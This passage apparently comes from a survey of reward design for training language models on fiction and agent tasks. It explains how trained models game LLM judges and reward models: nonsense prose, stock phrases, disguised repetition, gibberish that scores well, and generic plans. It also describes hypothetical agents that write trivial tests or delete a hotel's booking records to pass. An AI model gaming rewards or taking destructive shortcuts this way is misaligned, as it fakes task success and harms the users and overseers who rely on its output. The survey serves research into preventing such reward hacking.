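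Sclar and colleagues also looked for plot holes in stories that models had retold, using their best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second pass to check each finding. It reported errors in 31% of one set of fairy tales and in at least 45% of each model's summaries of them. In another set, it reported errors in 14% of the originals and in 27% to 53% of the models' present-day versions. One summary has a real plot hole, although each sentence around it is fine. It mentions that a dragon is asleep for a year and then has it chase the prince, leaving out the part where its brothers wake it.

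Some of the other reports are probably false alarms. The detector was right only 74% of the time on the short stories, and if it tends to flag magic as an error, that would inflate the count for fairy tales set in modern cities. Using the detector as a reward would encourage a model to remove magical elements such as the talking horse, as well as contradictions. It would also favour stories in which little happens, much as the five-point reward for overall quality made Llama's endings less complete.

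## Language-model judges and preference models as rewards for fiction

Readers who learn that Mara has phoned her dead grandmother can tell that something is wrong without a list of faults. LLM judges and preference-trained reward models are meant to make the same kind of overall judgment, giving a whole story one score without anyone having to specify which features count. Such a score could cover everything that verb classes, emotional arcs and stages leave out. But a program still computes it from the text, and a model trained on it learns to produce whatever raises it.

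### Predicting which story readers chose

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2026) measures how well language-model judges and preference models predict readers' choices. Its stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. Each test item has two stories for the same prompt, and the model must pick the one with more votes.

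Votes depend on more than quality, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. Every story needed at least ten votes, and the winner needed a clear lead. The winner also had to be the newer post, so it couldn't have won just by being visible for longer. Longer stories had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length didn't predict the winner.

On the 2,480 test pairs, where guessing gives 50%, the best general-purpose judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 73%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so current judges may do better. Fein and colleagues then trained reward models on 43,827 older pairs, and the best of these reached 78% with only eight billion parameters. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that readers prefer story A to story B is

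P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two stories' scores. A lead of one point means a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the votes. Teaching a similar model to write out its reasons before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%.

People wrote all the stories in that test. For a second test, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then showed crowdworkers the stories that the reward model had ranked first and last. The crowdworkers chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. Readers disagree with one another, so even a perfect reward model would fall well short of 100%. Still, the best and worst of 64 stories should be among the easiest to tell apart, and training depends on much finer distinctions.

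The votes also contain little information about coherence. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had a twist or a surprising joke, while losers tended to be dry. Some losers were incoherent, but this wasn't typical. This makes sense, because a story that gets ten votes on a writing forum is usually coherent. A reward model trained on these votes therefore has few chances to learn that incoherence is bad.

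Part of what a preference model learns may be simple features. Fein and colleagues trained a small network to find 32 features that distinguish winning from losing stories, and another program described them in words. A weighted sum of these features predicted 61% of held-out choices. Witty or darkly humorous dialogue counted in a story's favour, and long explanations of an invented world counted against it. A policy could learn to produce the favoured features even though nobody chose them in advance.

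### Judging machine-written stories

During training, a reward model has to judge stories written by language models. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,133 items to test this ability. Each item has four stories for one prompt, and the reward model must pick the best. Four language models ranked the machine-written stories, and people checked those rankings, or made their own where the models disagreed strongly.

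GPT-4o did best of the existing systems, with 66.3% accuracy. Guessing would give 25%, and several general-purpose reward models scored below that, the lowest at 14.9%. Existing reward models also did much worse when the right answer was a human-written story and the alternatives were written by language models. If they prefer machine-written stories, using these models as rewards would move a model further from human fiction. However, these comparisons always count the human-written story as the better one. The human stories come from a collection of WritingPrompts posts, so some of them may have been worse than the models' stories.

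Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs. The version based on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0% on the benchmark, and 77.5% on the items where the best story stood out mainly for its coherence. Training directly on pairs of human and machine-written stories had given poor results, because the two differ in so many superficial ways. So for some pairs, a language model rewrote a human story in a limited way, for example by changing only the ending so that it no longer fitted the plot. For others, two language models continued the same story, but only one was given the human author's continuation, and its version was labelled as better.

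Those methods and readership figures, which supplied 6,000 pairs, account for fewer than half of the pairs. For the rest, a language model chose the better of two stories, so StoryReward may have learned some of that model's preferences along with those of readers.

### High marks for nonsense

An LLM judge can misjudge texts that readers would find easy to judge. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at LMU Munich, started with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He made increasingly strange versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, then asked OpenAI's models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, the models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features on. One highly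 rated version includes the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

The tests covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which newer ones have since replaced. The article gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. After publishing an earlier experiment, Heilig also noticed that GPT began to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that OpenAI had trained the model to recognise them, which would have fixed those examples but not the general preference.

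Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who was not involved in the research, told the news agency AFP that people may not be so different from language-model judges. Readers sometimes admire prose they can't follow. But this mistake matters more in a judge used for training than in a single reader, because the judge scores thousands of stories and the model being trained can learn exactly what earns high scores.

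### Quality, bias and noise

It helps to split a judge's score for a story x into three parts:

S(x) = q(x) + b(x) + ε

Here q is the story's quality as readers see it. The bias, b, is the error that correlates with a recognisable feature of the text, such as its length or a solemn vocabulary. The noise, ε, is the remaining error, which follows no pattern a writer could learn.

As with the coherence classifiers, the noise mostly averages out during training, but the bias favours the same feature every time, so its effect accumulates.

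Suppose some versions of Mara's story end with the line "And in the silence of the hull, eternity exhaled." Readers think this line makes a story 0.5 points worse, but the judge's bias adds 1 point, so the line raises the score by 0.5 points on average. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2, the version with the line beats an otherwise equal version only about 57% of the time. Someone who looked at a few pairs would not notice the bias. Over 10,000 pairs, though, the average lead is still 0.5 points, with a standard error of only about 0.03. Training will therefore make the line more common, even though it makes each story worse.

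An accuracy test can easily miss this. If 2% of ordinary stories end with a line like that, only about 4% of pairs have it in exactly one story. A judge could get all of those pairs wrong and still score about 96% on the whole test, yet a model trained on that judge's scores could end every story with the line.

Quality often rises before it falls for the same reason. At first the model can find many changes that raise both q and b. As it uses up the easy improvements, more of the remaining differences in score come from bias.

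Some reward models scored below 25% on Xia and colleagues' benchmark, which is worse than guessing. Noise alone can only reduce a judge's accuracy to the level of guessing, so these models must have consistently preferred something that the better stories lacked.

Some of a judge's biases do little harm because the model being trained can't exploit them. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared pairs of texts during the development of Writing-Zero, a model for creative and everyday writing, it scored the first text higher about 60% of the time. Randomizing the order of the texts prevents the model being trained from exploiting this bias.

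### A more accurate judge that made a worse reward

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used two kinds of reward to train Qwen3-32B-Base, a model that had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. One, used with GRPO, was a scalar reward model, which reads a single text and returns a number. The other was a language model that compares two texts by writing criteria for the task, criticising both texts, and scoring each from 0 to 10.

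For each prompt, the program picks one of the model's own answers at random as the reference for the judge's comparisons. Each answer the judge prefers to the reference gets a reward of 1, and the others get −1. If the verdicts are too one-sided, the program discards the whole group, because the reference was probably unusually good or bad.

The scalar model agreed with people's choices on 64.7% of 1,036 pairs of creative texts and the comparing judge on 57.5%, but the scalar model was the worse reward. In the table, "in-house score" comes from a separate reward model that Jia and colleagues trained on human ratings of answers to their test prompts. "Tuned model" is a version that had already learned to follow instructions and to reason before answering.

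| | WritingBench | In-house score | Mean length | Added explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 | – | – |
| Base model, scalar reward | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Base model, comparing judge (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |
| Tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 | 1,251 | 125 |
| Tuned model, scalar reward | 8.77 | 3.69 | – | – |
| Tuned model, comparing judge (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 | – | – |

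In the added explanations, the model tells the user how well its text meets the request. Jia and colleagues don't state the unit of length, which for mostly Chinese text is probably characters or tokens. If the explanations count towards the total length, they make up 22% of the average answer from the model trained on the scalar reward and 4% of the average answer from Writing-Zero, and they account for more than half of the difference in length.

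The base model trained on the scalar reward sometimes wrote gibberish too, and much of its output became unreadable. Yet it got 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark scored by an LLM judge, which was the highest score in the comparison. Only the in-house reward model detected the problem.

The less accurate judge may have worked better because its reward is capped. A text that exploits a bias as far as possible earns 1, the same as a text slightly better than the reference, so there is less to gain from taking the bias to extremes. Writing task-specific criteria may also help the judge notice an irrelevant explanation. But Jia and colleagues changed the judge and the training algorithm together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

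Taking a majority vote over eight attempts raised the comparing judge's accuracy only from 57.5% to 59.2%. Most of its disagreement with people must therefore come from something more stable than randomness, either its own bias or inconsistency in the human choices. Training with this judge also didn't stop the model from explaining its own writing. When asked for a farewell card for a cat of 15 years, the model trained on the scalar reward offers four different cards and an analysis of their design, while Writing-R1 offers one card followed by five points explaining why it is moving.

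### Formulaic openings and disguised repetition

Adding structural rewards to a preference model doesn't necessarily make it harder to exploit. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5-32B to write texts of up to several thousand words, using GRPO and three rewards:

- The length reward is highest when the text falls within a target range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay.
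- The writing reward comes from a Bradley-Terry model trained on human preferences between texts.
- The format reward checks that the model plans before it answers, and penalises repeated content.

The program puts the three on a common scale and averages them, so that none dominates.

Wu and colleagues report that the model learned three habits. It opened texts with stock phrases such as "Early morning..." because these reliably scored well. It inserted sophisticated-sounding words that added no meaning. It also repeated passages with small changes in wording, because the length reward favors longer text and the format reward penalizes only obvious repetition. Stronger checks for repetition reduced this problem but didn't remove it. Wu and colleagues don't say how common any of these habits were.

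The finished model scored 8.69 on WritingBench, the highest of the models compared. This is weak evidence of good writing, because largely unreadable output could score 8.87 on the same benchmark. Literature and art was the model's worst domain, and the only one of six in which other models beat it. The other main test, Arena-Write, uses Qwen2.5-72B as its judge. The writing reward was built on the same model, so the judge and the reward may share some biases.

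### Training on readers' votes

The reward model from LitBench seems a good candidate for use as a training reward, since it predicted readers' votes better than any general-purpose judge that Fein and colleagues tested. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on the LitBench prompts, with 16 stories per prompt and the reward model's score as the only reward.

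The reward rose throughout, but the stories' score on EQ-Bench Creative Writing peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model also writes its reasoning before each story, and the share of this reasoning that mentioned r/WritingPrompts grew from 1% to 59%. The reward model never scored the reasoning, so habits can evidently spread to text that earns no reward directly.

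The word "galactic" doesn't make any one story bad, and a judge who reads one story at a time can't tell that all the others contain it too. GRPO can't correct this once it has happened, because a feature that all 16 stories share raises every score equally. The feature therefore drops out of the comparison, and GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages it.

### Penalties that change during training

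Baldo and colleagues' remedy, called Dynalize, looks for such habits while they are spreading and penalises them. It works in four steps:

1. After every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent stories. It sees each story's reward and whether that was above or below the average for its prompt.
2. It looks for flaws in the higher-scoring stories and writes a short description of each that someone could check by reading a single story. A flaw must appear for at least two different prompts.
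3. A second check discards descriptions that overlap with existing penalties, and at most one new penalty joins the list each time.
4. A smaller model checks every new story against the whole list. The program drops a penalty once the stories it checks no longer trigger it.

The reward becomes

r = r_RM − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered)

where r_RM is the reward model's score. Suppose a plain version of Mara's story scores 9.0, and a version with three sentimental epilogues scores 9.8. If the second version triggers one penalty for its length and another for its epilogues, its reward falls to 8.8 and training favours the plain version.

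| | Best EQ-Bench score | Final EQ-Bench score | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The gap in the last column means readers should prefer a story from the first model about 78% of the time, according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The EQ-Bench judge ranked the two models in the opposite order.

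GLM 5.2 described 15 habits in the course of training. The table paraphrases eight of them.

| Training step | Habit |
|---|---|
| 10 | Characters exchange dramatic lines that contradict each other or mean nothing |
| 15 | Garbled fragments and stray foreign characters appear in the middle of sentences |
| 40 | The stakes grow until the hero's actions affect whole planets |
| 50 | The story continues after its ending with paragraphs that repeat its themes |
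| 95 | An opponent hears one short speech and changes sides |
| 110 | A character's name changes partway through |
| 135 | A last-minute revelation shows that the hero's guilty act saved many lives |
| 180 | Each revelation leads straight to another, without advancing the plot |

The first habit closely resembles what Heilig found, and GLM 5.2 identified it after only ten training steps. The last habit resembles the list of discoveries in the first section, where Mara finds a key, then a coin, and so on, although nobody had instructed this reward model to count revelations.

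Several of the habits are failures of coherence, including the meaningless dialogue, the garbled fragments and the changing names. The reward model was trained on votes for forum stories, and popular ones rarely have such faults. The votes therefore taught it little about penalising them, which may be why it didn't prevent them. LitBench's training pairs also contained no stories above 2,048 tokens, or very roughly 1,500 words, though they favoured neither longer nor shorter ones. GLM 5.2 flagged stories running well past 2,000 words, a length for which the reward model had no training examples.

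### What the penalties can and can't repair

Each penalty is itself a small structural proxy and carries the same risks. One penalises system logs and other documents inserted into a story, and another penalises invented societies that serve as an allegory for one emotional lesson, though some good fiction uses both devices. The penalties have an advantage over a fixed list because GLM 5.2 writes each one in response to something the model is overusing, and the program can drop it later.

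The method can also act too late. If all 16 stories for a prompt trigger a penalty, each loses the same 0.5 points and the comparison between them doesn't change, so the method works only if some stories avoid the habit. In a second experiment, on counselling conversations, the share of replies opening with "Okay" grew just as fast with the method as without it, until a penalty explicitly covered that word.

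The only evidence that the stories improved comes from GLM 5.2, which both wrote the penalties and graded the EQ-Bench stories. A model that learns to avoid what GLM 5.2 penalizes will naturally get higher grades from it. In the counselling experiment, two other LLM judges rated the same conversations and agreed that the method helped, which reduces this concern but doesn't rule it out for stories. The benchmark is also a doubtful guide to literary quality, since its rubric ranked leading models' writing above that of *The New Yorker*.

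A more obvious repair would be to correct the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this with counselling, adding about 15,000 training pairs in which the better reply had none of the known habits and the worse reply had at least one. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on held-out human choices (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained a policy on it, the reward again kept rising while the quality ratings rose and then fell. Most of the policy's habits were new, because removing the biases that a policy has already exploited leaves others for it to exploit.

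### When people judged the results

Most of the evidence so far, both for and against these rewards, comes from LLM judges. Fein and colleagues had crowdworkers compare a reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked stories, and three other projects also used human judges.

| | Use of the score | What people compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoryReward | Choosing the best of 16 stories | Its choice and the choices of other reward models | Its choice was worse in fewer than 30% of cases |
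| Writing-R1 | Training | Texts before and after training | 47 better, 106 the same, 13 worse |
| Writing-R1 | Training | Its texts and those of the model trained on the scalar reward | 28 better, 120 the same, 18 worse |
| LongWriter-Zero | Training | Its texts and those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B | People preferred LongWriter-Zero overall |

The StoryReward test is the only one of these that was entirely about fiction. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts. Two people ranked the stories independently, and a third settled disagreements. This is good evidence that StoryReward picks better stories than other reward models. But Llama was never trained on StoryReward's score, so it could not have learned to exploit it. Xia and colleagues also don't report how much better StoryReward's choices were than stories picked at random.

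The before-and-after comparison for Writing-R1 is the best evidence from human judgments that training on a judge can improve writing. The 47 to 13 result is very unlikely to be luck. But the test prompts covered creative and everyday writing, including cards, captions and messages to friends, so it's unclear how far the result applies to stories.

Writing-R1's lead over the model trained on the scalar reward is much weaker. People preferred Writing-R1 in 28 of 166 cases, preferred the other model in 18, and saw no difference in 120, and a split of 28 to 18 could easily arise by chance. So the scalar reward had probably improved the tuned model's writing too, even though it had driven the untuned base model to gibberish. The tuned model already wrote well and needed to change less.

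To evaluate LongWriter-Zero, three annotators compared answers to real users' requests, only some of which were for fiction. They declared more ties than GPT-4.1 did on the same kind of comparison, but still preferred LongWriter-Zero overall. The reward was only one reason for this preference. Before reinforcement learning, the model was also trained on 30 billion tokens of additional text, mostly from books. Leaving out that training lowered its Arena-Write rating from 1,447 to 1,221, and leaving out both that training and the planning before each answer lowered it to 668.

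## Rewarding plans that help predict the next chapter

For a published novel, a program can base the reward on what the author wrote instead of estimating what readers would like, as preference models and LLM judges have to do. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained a model to plan the next chapter of a book and rewarded each plan for how much it helped a second, fixed model predict the real chapter. They call this reward VR-CLI (verifiable rewards via completion likelihood improvement). It doesn't use a list of events or stages, or a rating of the plan's quality.

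### A planner and a writer

The first model, the planner, receives five things:

- a sketch of the whole book's plot
- a summary of the chapters so far
- notes on the three main characters
- the full text of the previous chapter
- a short synopsis of the next chapter

The first model, the planner, reasons about this material and then produces a plan. The second model, the writer, gets the same material plus the plan. Both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, but only the planner is trained.

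Planning a chapter from a synopsis is much easier than inventing one. The synopsis averages 154 tokens, compared with about 2,500 for the chapter. For a longer version of Mara's story, it might say that Mara shows the boat to her neighbour, who recognises it. The planner would then have to work out how the neighbour knows the boat and how the conversation goes. The plot sketch even covers the book's ending. A writer using this system on a new book would have to supply both the synopsis and the plot sketch.

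### From likelihood to reward

The improvement is the percentage by which the plan lowers the writer's perplexity on the real chapter:

I = (1 − PPL(y | x, a) / PPL(y | x)) × 100

Here x is the material about the book, a is the plan, y is the author's chapter, and PPL is the perplexity per token. Thresholds then turn the improvement into a reward:

| Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
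| 0.05% to just under 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to just under 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

Suppose the author of Mara's story reveals in the next chapter that the neighbour helped build the boat. Suppose also that the writer's perplexity on this chapter is 20 without a plan.

| Plan | Perplexity with the plan | Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour helped to build the boat | 19.5 | 2.5% | 1 |
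| The neighbour remembers seeing the boat years ago | 19.7 | 1.5% | 0.9 |
| Mara and the neighbour have an emotional talk | 19.9 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| The neighbour wants to steal the boat | 20.2 | −1% | 0 |

The average reward is 0.6, so GRPO makes the first two plans more likely and the other two less likely.

These percentages are small because most words in a chapter depend far more on the words just before them than on any plan. But over 2,500 tokens, a 2% fall in perplexity makes the whole chapter about 10²² times as probable. Before training, the planner's plans made the real chapters slightly harder to predict on average (−0.06%). Giving half the maximum reward for a tiny improvement let the planner learn from its few early successes.

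### Thirty novels and twenty judgments

Gurung and Lapata used 30 novels, all published in 2024 or later so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. They trained on 1,004 chapters from 22 of the books and kept four books for testing. The planner wrote 16 plans for each chapter.

The study compared the trained planner with three alternatives: the writer with no plan, the writer with a plan from the untrained planner, and a writer fine-tuned directly on the real chapters. The judges, who work in creative writing, read the material about the book and then two versions of the next chapter, which took about half an hour per pair. Each comparison covered five chapters from each test book, with one judgment per chapter.

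The table converts the published percentages into counts. "13–4" means judges preferred the trained planner's chapter 13 times and the alternative 4 times, and the other 3 judgments were ties.

| | Against no plan | Against an untrained plan | Against the fine-tuned writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 9–8 | 10–6 | 17–2 |
| Characters | 7–8 | 8–5 | 17–2 |
| Development | 9–8 | 10–5 | 17–2 |
| Creativity | 13–3 | 12–5 | 16–3 |
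| Language | 12–3 | 10–7 | 16–2 |
| Overall | 13–4 | 11–6 | 18–2 |

The fine-tuned writer was easy to beat because it overfitted and repeated itself. The comparison with the untrained planner is the best test of the reward, because the two systems differ only in the planner's training. Judges favoured the trained planner on every criterion, but the overall split of 11 to 6 could easily be due to chance.

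The trained planner's overall lead is more convincing against the writer with no plan, but the clear gains were in creativity and language, even though the same model wrote the prose in both cases. The planner was level on plot and slightly behind on characters, which a plan should mainly affect. Those two criteria are also the closest to coherence, since they covered whether events followed logically and whether characters stayed consistent.

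With 3-billion-parameter models, the method barely worked. Judges preferred the trained planner to no plan by only 9 to 8 overall. They preferred it to the untrained planner by 10 to 6 overall, but favored the untrained planner by 8 to 5 on creativity and 8 to 6 on language.

The results also varied by genre. This table is for the larger models, and some books count towards two genres.

| | Improvement, untrained plans | Improvement, trained plans | Overall, against no plan | Overall, against an untrained plan |
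|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68% | 1.68% | 5–0 | 3–1 |
| Fantasy | 0.50% | 1.11% | 4–4 | 6–4 |
| Romance | 0.27% | 0.91% | 2–2 | 3–2 |
| Historical | −0.33% | 0.60% | 6–2 | 5–3 |

Gurung and Lapata highlight their science fiction result, but it comes from five chapters of a single novel. In fantasy and romance, the trained model's plans made the real chapters easier to predict, but judges liked chapters written from those plans no better than chapters written without a plan.

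Across 60 pairs of chapters, the improvement had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the judges' preferences. This is some evidence that the reward measures something readers care about, but the correlation is modest for a score that training will push up. Laidlaw and colleagues' argument implies that a weakly correlated proxy needs a heavy penalty for moving away from the original model. Gurung and Lapata used a very light one, with a coefficient of 0.000001, while some software defaults to 0.05. They found that this worked better, but suggest that a heavier penalty might reduce the repetition in the planner's reasoning.

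### What the reward can and cannot detect

A plan can't earn this reward just by mentioning the right kind of event. A sentence like "They adored the party", which satisfied Tambwekar and colleagues' goal of falling in love, would earn a reward only if it made the author's chapter easier to predict. The reward also doesn't penalize surprising events, which matters because predictability can be a defect in fiction. A plan that correctly includes an author's twist earns a high reward.

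Freezing the writer also protects the prose, because the planner can't raise its reward by changing how the writer uses language. The chapters written from trained plans were about as long and as varied in vocabulary as the others.

However, the reward gives no credit for a good chapter that the author didn't write. If a plan has Mara finish the boat herself but the author has her sell it, the plan will probably earn nothing, however good the resulting chapter would be. Lu and colleagues' reward for outlines had the same weakness. The synopsis reduces the problem here by telling the planner roughly what happens, but it also leaves the planner less to contribute.

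The reward also treats every token of the chapter alike. A sentence that changes the whole story may be only 1% of the text, and a plan can raise the reward a lot just by supplying a name. Suppose the neighbour's son Tobias appears in the character notes but not in the synopsis, and the writer gives his name a 1 in 1,000 chance where it first appears. If a plan that mentions Tobias raises this to 1 in 2, the chapter becomes 500 times as probable. Over 2,500 tokens that is an improvement of about 0.25%, enough for half the maximum reward.

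The planner has no information that the writer lacks, so it can only guess such details or repeat them from the material. Training seems to have encouraged repetition. The share of three-word sequences in the planner's reasoning that did not appear in the material it was given fell from 61% before training to 30% afterwards. Repeating a relevant fact just before the chapter may well help the writer predict the chapter, but it is a much simpler skill than planning.

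Finally, the reward can't detect contradictions in the writer's chapters, because training uses only the author's chapters. A program that finds plot holes might fill this gap. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) trained Qwen to detect the planted plot holes in the FlawedFictions benchmark, which raised its accuracy from 57% to 89%. But adding a length penalty to a version of this training cut the answers to six tokens and raised accuracy to 94%. A model that needs so little reasoning may be recognising the style of the rewritten passages rather than finding contradictions, so it could be a poor reward for coherence.

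### A worse plan with a higher score

Gurung and Lapata print two plans for the tenth chapter of Grady Hendrix's *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, in which girls at a home for unwed mothers cast a spell on their doctor. The untrained planner produced a sensible plan in which the girls gather an egg, a lemon and other ingredients, the egg turns black, and the doctor starts vomiting. This plan improved the prediction by 1.50%.

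The trained planner's plan mentions the spell only briefly. It then reunites a character with her daughter and says that the story is over, which can't be right for chapter 10. Several of its sentences are variations on "The chapter ends with a sense of closure". Yet this plan improved the prediction by 2.58%, so it would earn a reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for the sensible plan, and training would favour the worse plan.

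In their later paper, Gurung and colleagues report that this was a general problem. The original reward led the planner to write generic advice, such as saying that the chapter is interesting. They describe this as a form of mode collapse, in which a model produces much the same output whatever the input.

The thresholds may have contributed. Suppose a specific plan is right one time in five, and that it improves the prediction by 2.5% when it is right and makes it worse otherwise. Its average reward is 0.2. A vague plan that always improves the prediction by 0.1% gets 0.5 every time. The planner would therefore learn to write vague plans, even though a human author would find the specific one more useful.

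### Subtracting what helps any chapter

Gurung and colleagues changed the reward to penalise plans that also help to predict a random chapter from a different book:

R = I(real chapter) − 0.5 × I(random chapter)

If a generic plan improves the prediction of the real chapter by 2% and of the random one by 1.8%, it now gets 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. A specific plan that improves the prediction of the real chapter by 1.6% and makes the random one 0.4% harder to predict gets 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8. The generic plan would have scored higher under the old reward.

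The ratio of distinct words to total words in the plans rose from 0.046 to 0.136. For a chapter of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*, the old planner wrote that "the chapter is an important chapter in the story". In the new planner's version, a police officer tells Louise that she has been accused of involvement in a disappearance, and Louise responds with sarcasm while worrying about her brother.

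The new reward can still give credit to plans that aren't specific to the next chapter. With a weight of 0.5, a plan that helps predict every chapter equally keeps half its score. A plan for the wrong chapter of the right book may do well, because the random chapter comes from another book with different characters, and the plan won't help predict it. Gurung and colleagues considered taking the random chapter from the same book, but this could discourage the model from including true facts about the characters in its plans.

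Creative-writing professionals again compared the resulting chapters, with 20 judgments for each pair of methods, and the trained planner did better than the untrained one. This makes it more likely that training on some form of this reward helps. But the judges didn't compare chapters from the old and new rewards, so there is no direct evidence that readers noticed the better plans.

### Likelihood rewards in other work

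The same idea is also used outside fiction. *NOVER* (2025) uses perplexity to reward a model's reasoning on many kinds of text. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), NOVER ranks the attempts at each prompt instead of using fixed thresholds. The survey also describes Direct Reasoning Optimization, which gives more weight to the tokens whose probability varies most between attempts. For a novel, this could shift credit from routine words to those that depend on the plan, though it might favour names as well as plot.

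Freezing the writer is important. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested likelihood rewards on models that learned to reason and to predict the reference answer at the same time. On long answers, such as mathematical proofs, the models largely stopped reasoning. One model's average reasoning fell from 474 tokens to 9, and it predicted the answers no better than a model fine-tuned on them without any reasoning. Interventions that kept the reasoning long made the predictions worse. In Gurung and Lapata's method, the frozen writer can't learn to do without the plan, and an empty plan would be unlikely to get any reward.

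Results on creative writing are mixed. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a baseline called RL-Logit, which appears to use a likelihood reward, raised a 3-billion-parameter model's poetry score only from 50.8 to 51.1 out of 100, while the paper's own method reached 74.1.

*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) had more success by combining two rewards. One ranks a model's attempts by how probable they make a reference text. The other counts the reasoning steps that contain a word such as "wait" or "but" and make the reference text more probable. The count has diminishing returns, to discourage needlessly long reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored 71.9 on EQ-Bench Creative Writing before reinforcement learning, 72.9 after training with both rewards, and 68.6 after training with the step count alone. These scores come from an LLM judge, but they suggest that rewarding steps that look like careful thinking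 can make the finished writing worse, even when only steps that improve a prediction are counted.

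## Rewarding steps and milestones in language agents

A language agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web, and reading the result of each before choosing the next. A task can take hundreds of actions, and often the only obvious thing to reward is success at the end. As with stories, this reward comes late and doesn't show which choices led to it, so developers look for something to score along the way.

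Suppose a hotel's booking program sends invoices to guests who have cancelled, and an agent has to fix the fault. The final reward is 1 if the code passes a set of hidden tests and 0 if it doesn't. Developers could add milestone rewards, which the agent earns by reaching states that a program can check. One milestone might be writing a test that fails on the faulty code, and another might be making that test pass. Developers could also add process rewards for individual steps, which usually come from a process reward model that scores each step based on the task and the steps before it.

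The case for extra rewards is strongest when success is rare. If a task has ten stages and the agent gets through each one 60% of the time, it finishes only 0.6% of its attempts. When GRPO samples eight attempts, all eight fail about 95% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them because their rewards are equal. With a point for each completed stage, the rewards would nearly always differ.

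But the check for a milestone can be as loose as the verb class that counted "They adored the party" as falling in love. The agent could write a test that always fails, then edit it so that it always passes. If it earned a point for every passing test, it could write fifty trivial ones. Developers can prevent this repetition by rewarding each milestone only once or by using potential-based bonuses, which leave the best policy unchanged, but neither method ensures that a test checks anything.

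### Adding up the scores

Process reward models can score any step, so nobody has to write a check for each stage. They work well for choosing among finished answers. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained one on PRM800K, a dataset of maths solutions in which people marked each step as right or wrong, and used it to pick from 1,024 answers that another model had written for each question. On the MATH benchmark, the chosen answers were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a single attempt and 57.4% for picking the most common answer.

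Training on such scores has a worse record. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model, which learned from checks of its final answers, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Cheng and colleagues blame the way training combines the scores. When researchers choose among finished answers, they typically judge each answer by its worst step, because one wrong step can ruin a solution. Reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up instead, so the credit for step t is

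Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the score of each step and γ is the discount factor. Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum:

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

where w is the worst step. Steps up to and including the worst one share the blame for it, and later steps get no credit at all.

Here is a run in which the agent makes one fatal mistake. The scores are invented and γ is 1.

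| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the fault report | 0.9 | 3.0 | −0.9 |
| Finds the code that creates invoices | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| Writes a test for cancelled bookings | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| Deletes every cancelled booking from the database | −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| Runs the tests, which pass | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Writes a clear summary | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

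The invoices do stop, but the hotel has lost its records. When the step scores are summed, even the deletion gets positive credit, because two steps with good scores follow it. Suppose a second run finds the fault, fixes it and tests the fix, with scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. Its total is 2.0, so the sum ranks it below the run that destroyed the records, which totals 3.0. Using the minimum ranks the second run higher, because its lowest score is 0.6 and the first run's is −0.9. Ten more summaries would add 7 points to the first run's total but leave its minimum unchanged.

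The sum also depends on where zero falls on the scale. Subtracting 1 from every score changes the totals to −3.0 and −1.0, so the shorter run now has the higher total. The same subtraction lowers both minimums by 1, which doesn't change their order.

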